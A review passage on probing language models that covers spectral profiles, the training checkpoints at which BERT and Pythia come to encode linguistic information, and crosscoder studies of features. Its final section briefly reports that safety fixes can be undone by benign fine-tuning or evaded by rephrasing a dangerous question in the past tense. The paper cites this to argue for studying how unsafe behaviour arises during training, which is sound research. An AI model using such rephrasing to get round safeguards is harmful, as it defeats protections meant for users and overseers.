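Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the profiles for sentiment, topic and inference overlapped by 99% to 100%, more than those for any two languages. The word-level tasks overlapped with each other by 85% to 93%, but with the whole-text tasks by only 12% to 37%. So you can clearly tell from a profile whether a task labels words or whole texts, but not whether it is sentiment analysis or inference. Profiles may agree across languages mostly because a word-level task is word-level in every language.

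The overlap measure may also hide differences where they matter most. The paper doesn't give the formula for the percentage, but if the formula divides the total difference by the number of weights, the slowest components hardly affect the result. The low and mid-low bands together have only 9 of the 512 weights, so two filters could disagree completely on all nine and still overlap by 98%.

Some of the agreement between languages may also come from shared content, because the question-answering data contain the same questions in all six languages and the inference data are translations from English. All six languages have plenty of training data. The authors leave languages with less of it to future work and call for tests on other models. The multilingual results come only from the last layer of mBERT, and Müller-Eberstein added no other models when he reprinted the study in his thesis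 two years later.

### Models that read from left to right

Applying the filter to models that predict the next word is a problem because each coefficient is a sum over the whole text, so a later word affects the filtered embeddings of earlier ones. The authors do not discuss this, but it follows from the formula. If the last value in 3, 1, 3, 1 changes to 5, the constant component rises from 2 to 3 at every position, including the first.

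The filter can add information from later words to a word's embedding. This matters less for BERT, whose embeddings already draw on the whole text, than for a left-to-right model, whose embedding of the fifth word can't otherwise contain information about the sixth. A probe might then find the topic at the start of a text, before the model has processed the words that reveal it. Testing what such a model carries forward requires a filter that uses only the current and earlier positions.

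Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with two left-to-right models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rebuilds each embedding from a few active features out of a large set, here 16,384. Their version gives each feature a memory h, which they update at each token t by

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

where aₜ is the feature's new activation and λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, half of what a feature holds fades within about seven tokens, while a λ close to 1 preserves it for much longer.

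They then joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject. The probe did nearly as well with the slowest features as with features selected using the subject labels, and much worse with the fastest ones. This supports the claim about topics without relying on later words. The averaging problem remains, since a slow feature's memory is itself a running average. But in ordinary sparse autoencoders, which have no memory, they found that the signal along a feature's direction lasted longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so part of the slow signal is in the embeddings themselves.

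The evidence on parts of speech is weaker. Luo and colleagues found that fast features often respond to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, but they did not measure how well those features predict parts of speech. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained one fifth of their features to stay similar between neighboring tokens. Those features grouped exam questions by subject, while the remaining features grouped tokens by part of speech. Because the training imposes the split between smooth features and the rest, the result is weak evidence of how the model itself divides the two kinds of information. The link between smoothness and subject is still a finding, because the training used no labels for subject or part of speech.

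The balance between slow and fast components also depends on the layer. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar a model's embeddings are at positions a given number of tokens apart. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers, and removing long-lasting features reduced this similarity. A profile from the last layer, such as those in *Spectral Probing*, may therefore differ from one halfway through the same model.

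## When linguistic information appears during training

All the probes so far were applied to finished models, so they can't show when a model began to encode something. To find that out, *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) applied probes to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different steps during training. Each step updates the model's parameters once, here after 256 pairs of sentences.

### 290 models and nine tasks

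Müller-Eberstein and colleagues started from MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models that differ in their seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting values. For five seeds, the set contains the untrained model and 28 checkpoints from step 20,000 to step 2 million.

By step 20,000, the first public checkpoint, the models already encoded nearly as much about many tasks as they did at the end of training. The authors therefore trained the five models again from the same starting values and saved 29 earlier checkpoints, one at step 10, then one every 100 steps up to step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. The original training text wasn't public, so they built a similar collection from Wikipedia and books. They kept training to step 40,000 to compare their models with the public ones, and the probes' scores on the two sets matched well.

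They trained a probe for each of nine tasks on each of 290 models (58 checkpoints from each of five seeds), for a total of 2,610 probes. Each probe takes a weighted average of all the layers as input and learns the layer weights along with the task. In the table, a task has leveled off once its F1 reaches 90% of its final value.

| Task | Labels | F1 during training |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 51 | levels off by step 10,000 |
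| Topic | 20 | levels off by step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags (types of word meaning) | 69 | similar, but more variable |
| Dependency relations | 36 | levels off around step 100,000 |
| Coreference | 2 | levels off around step 100,000 |
| Named entities | 18 entity types | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment | 2 | early rise, small second rise after step 100,000 |
| Inference | 3 | early rise, small second rise after step 100,000 |
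| Question answering | 2 | mostly near the 50% baseline, small rise after step 100,000 |

### The steep phase

F1 rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a period the authors call the critical learning phase. This phase ends after 0.5% of the full training, but 10,000 steps would have been 1% of the original BERT's training, which lasted only 1 million steps. The models' errors in predicting masked words began to fall after about 100 steps, well before the probes detected more linguistic information in them.

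Codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit a task's labels together with the probe, followed a similar curve but kept improving for longer. The reported value is a ratio to the untrained model's codelength, so that what a probe can achieve by memorizing random embeddings doesn't count as learning. Part-of-speech information became more compact even after F1 had leveled off. In coreference, question answering and inference, F1 rose little while codelength improved steadily.

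The probes' subspaces also rotated from one checkpoint to the next, by a lot in the first 100 steps, less until step 1,000, about 45° at a time in the steep phase, and only 5–20° at the end. The real slowdown is larger than these angles suggest, because checkpoints in the steep phase are 1,000 steps apart and the public ones are more than 70,000 steps apart on average. The authors don't report the angle between two probes trained separately on the same checkpoint, so some of the final 5–20° may come from randomness in training the probes.

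### Is it the learning rate?

The learning rate controls how much each step changes the parameters. BERT's training raises it gradually during a warm-up and then lowers it for the rest of training. According to the paper's appendix, the warm-up lasts 10,000 steps, so it ends at the same step as the steep phase.

A falling learning rate can't explain why F1 levels off there, because the rate peaks at step 10,000 and then takes almost 2 million steps to come down. The angles stay near 45° throughout the steep phase while the rate grows about tenfold, so they don't simply follow the rate either.

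The steep phase might start much earlier with a shorter warm-up. If the learning rate rises evenly during warm-up, the first 1,000 steps add up to only about 50 steps at the full rate, and the first 10,000 to about 5,000. The paper doesn't vary the warm-up, so the step numbers describe this training schedule and may not carry over to others.

### Layers and shared information

To summarize where in the model a probe finds its information, the authors average the layer numbers using the probe's weight on each layer. Equal weights on layers 4 and 8, for example, give 6. Between steps 100 and 1,000, this average moved into the lower half of the model for every task, then climbed until about step 10,000. The tasks spread out only over the following hundreds of thousands of steps, as topic moved to lower layers, syntax settled in the middle, and sentiment and inference moved higher. Earlier researchers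 had found a similar order in finished BERT models, and it seems to emerge late in training. The weights stay spread over several layers, however, so the average shows only roughly where the information is.

The arrangement may also depend on what a model learns to predict. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch and found that the training objective strongly affected which layers encoded a linguistic structure and how that encoding developed during training.

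Angles between the BERT probes for different tasks mostly matched what a linguist would expect. The probes for parts of speech and dependency relations used similar subspaces, those for question answering and inference shared parts of theirs, and the topic probe's was more separate. The overlap was greatest between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and then weakened. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that training a model on several related tasks might therefore work best early on, but they didn't test this.

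Some of this overlap has little to do with learning, since the pattern was already visible at step 0. This is probably because the labels are related. For example, "the" is a determiner in both the part-of-speech and the dependency data, so probes that memorize words will use similar directions. Angles also depend on how many labels each task has, so comparing the same pair of tasks over time is safer than comparing different pairs.

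### What the models learn late

After step 10,000, scores changed little for determiners and pronouns, and for times and numbers among the named entities. Scores kept improving for nouns and for the names of people, organizations, products and events. The authors attribute the later gains to growing knowledge of the world. Frequency may be part of the reason, since there are few determiners, all of them common, while most names are rare and a model needs much more text to see them often.

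Relations between clauses leveled off only toward step 100,000, and modifiers gained more after that. Sentiment and inference improved again around the same time, so the authors suspect the models were learning to use longer stretches of context. Relations between clauses were also among the hardest for DepProbe to identify in finished models.

The probes showed the same phases when tested on other kinds of text, such as telephone conversations and tweets. There was no period in which only the scores on these texts improved.

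### Fine-tuning and smaller languages

Developers care less about a probe's score than about how well the model works after fine-tuning. The authors fine-tuned models from pre-training steps 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 2 million. For most tasks, starting from step 20,000 gave 90–95% of the final score, but step 5,000 was too early. Part-of-speech tagging needed no pre-training. Dependency relations improved up to the last checkpoint, and question answering became usable only after step 20,000.

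Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that pre-training starts to yield benefits at around 10,000 steps, when BERT has seen 133 million tokens. At least 60 languages in OSCAR, a large collection of web text, have that much. So developers could train useful encoders for many languages with far less text than English.

The estimate is reasonable but optimistic. The fine-tuning test has no checkpoint between steps 5,000 and 20,000, and by step 20,000 the model has seen about 266 million tokens. All the models were English, and the fine-tuning datasets were large, with 550,000 labeled examples for inference. Many of the 60 languages probably have no comparable dataset.

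### Why different seeds give different angles

Probes on the authors' retrained models and the public ones were about 60° apart, compared with more than 80° for models from different seeds. The retrained and public models shared starting values but not the exact training text. The authors take this to mean that starting values influence a model's representations more than small differences in the data do.

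That may be true of the coordinates, but models trained from different seeds could still encode the same information. Nothing makes them put it on the same axes, whereas models with the same starting values get a common layout from those values.

The other measures suggest that the information is similar. F1 and the average layer at which the probes found each task both differed little between seeds. A direct comparison would first have to align the models, for instance by finding the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings of a set of sentences onto the other's.

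### The risk of probing one checkpoint

The authors warn that results from a single checkpoint may not hold later in training, especially if the model has seen too little text. For example, null-space projection is used to remove bias by training a probe to find the directions that encode, say, gender, and then removing them from the embeddings, but the information may move if training continues.

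Suppose a gender direction turns by 45° after someone has identified it. Removing the old direction then leaves about 71% of the new direction's length (the sine of 45°), and a classifier could still use what remains. A turn of 20° leaves 34%. The authors didn't test this on real bias data, and the problem doesn't arise if the directions come from the checkpoint that people will use.

They also list limits of their study. It is correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use the information the probes find. Linear probes may miss complex information, particularly in question answering and inference. The study covers only BERT because scores for the larger left-to-right models they tried had already leveled off at the earliest available checkpoint.

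### The same probes on left-to-right models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the 2023 findings. Müller-Eberstein is a co-author, but Plank is not. The team trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word, giving each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters ten seeds in total. They applied the same kind of probe to seven of the nine tasks, leaving out question answering and inference.

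F1 again rose rapidly between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 at every model size. The curves had almost the same shape across sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for codelength. Most of the steep phase comes after Pythia's warm-up ends near step 2,000, which is evidence that the warm-up isn't its only cause. The angles followed the schedule more closely than in BERT, peaking around the end of the warm-up and then falling to about 20°.

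The timing of the steep phase in Pythia and BERT matches when measured in training steps, but not in tokens. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so its steep phase runs from roughly 2 billion to 20 billion tokens, while BERT's ends at 133 million. It is therefore risky to treat 133 million tokens as a general threshold. The number of updates may matter more than the amount of text, although the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

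*PolyPythias* doesn't confirm all of the BERT results. Codelength stabilized at around step 10,000, so there is less sign of the long improvement seen in BERT. The paper also doesn't report how tasks spread over layers or how much their subspaces overlapped.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, asked whether training is still acting on a subspace at a given moment. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, they calculated the gradient of the model's prediction error, which shows how small changes to an embedding would affect that error. They then measured the share of the squared gradient that fell inside a probe's subspace. A part-of-speech probe in Pythia-410M uses 15 of 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would contain about 1.5%. A share of 6% would be four times that, or 2 on their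 logarithmic scale. From this score they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random labels.

This measure first peaked before the probe's score rose fastest in 11 of their 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, some of them after the probe's score had leveled off. That supports the 2023 finding that a flat score can hide continuing change. The order of events is less certain, because when Wang and colleagues dated each task by the point at which half of the total effect had accumulated, that point came before the rise in only 4 of 12 tasks. They also stress that the measure doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

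### Following single features

A probe can find only the properties a researcher has labeled. Crosscoders avoid this limit by building on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild embeddings from a few active features. A crosscoder does this for several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share the same features, but each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present there.

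Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features began to form near step 1,000. Their directions before that step were nearly perpendicular to their directions after it, which then changed slowly. Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Something similar could explain why BERT's prediction errors fell before its probe scores rose.

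Ge and colleagues tested whether the features matter by removing them. In Pythia-160M, deleting a few dozen was enough to disrupt tasks such as subject-verb agreement, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore performance. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the features than a probe can give. The study resembles the 2023 one, but it follows features that the crosscoder finds and doesn't measure when whole tasks become readable.

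Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They estimated how much removing each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and divided that effect among three checkpoints. In Pythia, a feature for the word ending "-ans" had 53% of its effect after 1 billion tokens of training, 33% after 4 billion and 15% after 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint.

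Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed flat, while the important features kept shifting from those for specific words to those for broader grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features for single languages gradually gave way to shared ones, though less so for Hindi and Arabic. Bayazit and colleagues therefore also found that representations kept changing after performance stabilized, and they provide some causal evidence. They caution that they estimated effects from gradients, which doesn't guarantee a causal relationship.

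The choice of checkpoints also affects these results. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used crosscoders on the part of Pythia-1B that turns its final embeddings into word predictions. When the earliest checkpoints were included, 24.1% of features peaked early and then faded, compared with 0.02% in a crosscoder trained only on checkpoints from step 256 onward. A study that starts late can therefore miss a whole class of features. The BERT study avoided this problem by training its own early checkpoints.

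### Word forms, meaning and safety

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared when models learn word forms and when their embeddings settle. They wrote roughly 30 pairs such as "I love books" and "I love book" and, without using probes, measured which ending Pythia, OLMo and GPT-2 models assigned the higher probability. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms leveled off between 1 billion and 10 billion training tokens, while the embeddings of the tested words approached their final state only after 100 billion.

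The authors conclude that models learn morphology before meaning. But their second measure is a weak test of meaning, because embeddings can move for many reasons unrelated to it. The result is closer to the 2023 finding that representations keep changing after performance settles. It doesn't test the order in which the BERT models acquired syntax and semantics.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for studying training in general. They say that developers usually try to correct bias or unsafe behavior after training, without knowing how it arose, and that these fixes break easily. Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo them, and rephrasing a dangerous question in the past tense can get around them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict such behavior from early checkpoints, intervene during training, and eventually design training that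 avoids the problem.

Biderman and colleagues also criticize interpretability research that examines only one checkpoint. Neurons that respond to a single class of input once looked like a promising way to understand models, but later researchers found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training. The paper contains no new experiments, so it supports the approach of the 2023 study without testing its claims. It does describe an intervention of the kind that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recommend for future work. Angelica Chen and colleagues changed when syntactic structure formed inside a model and confirmed that this structure led to the model's later gains in grammar.
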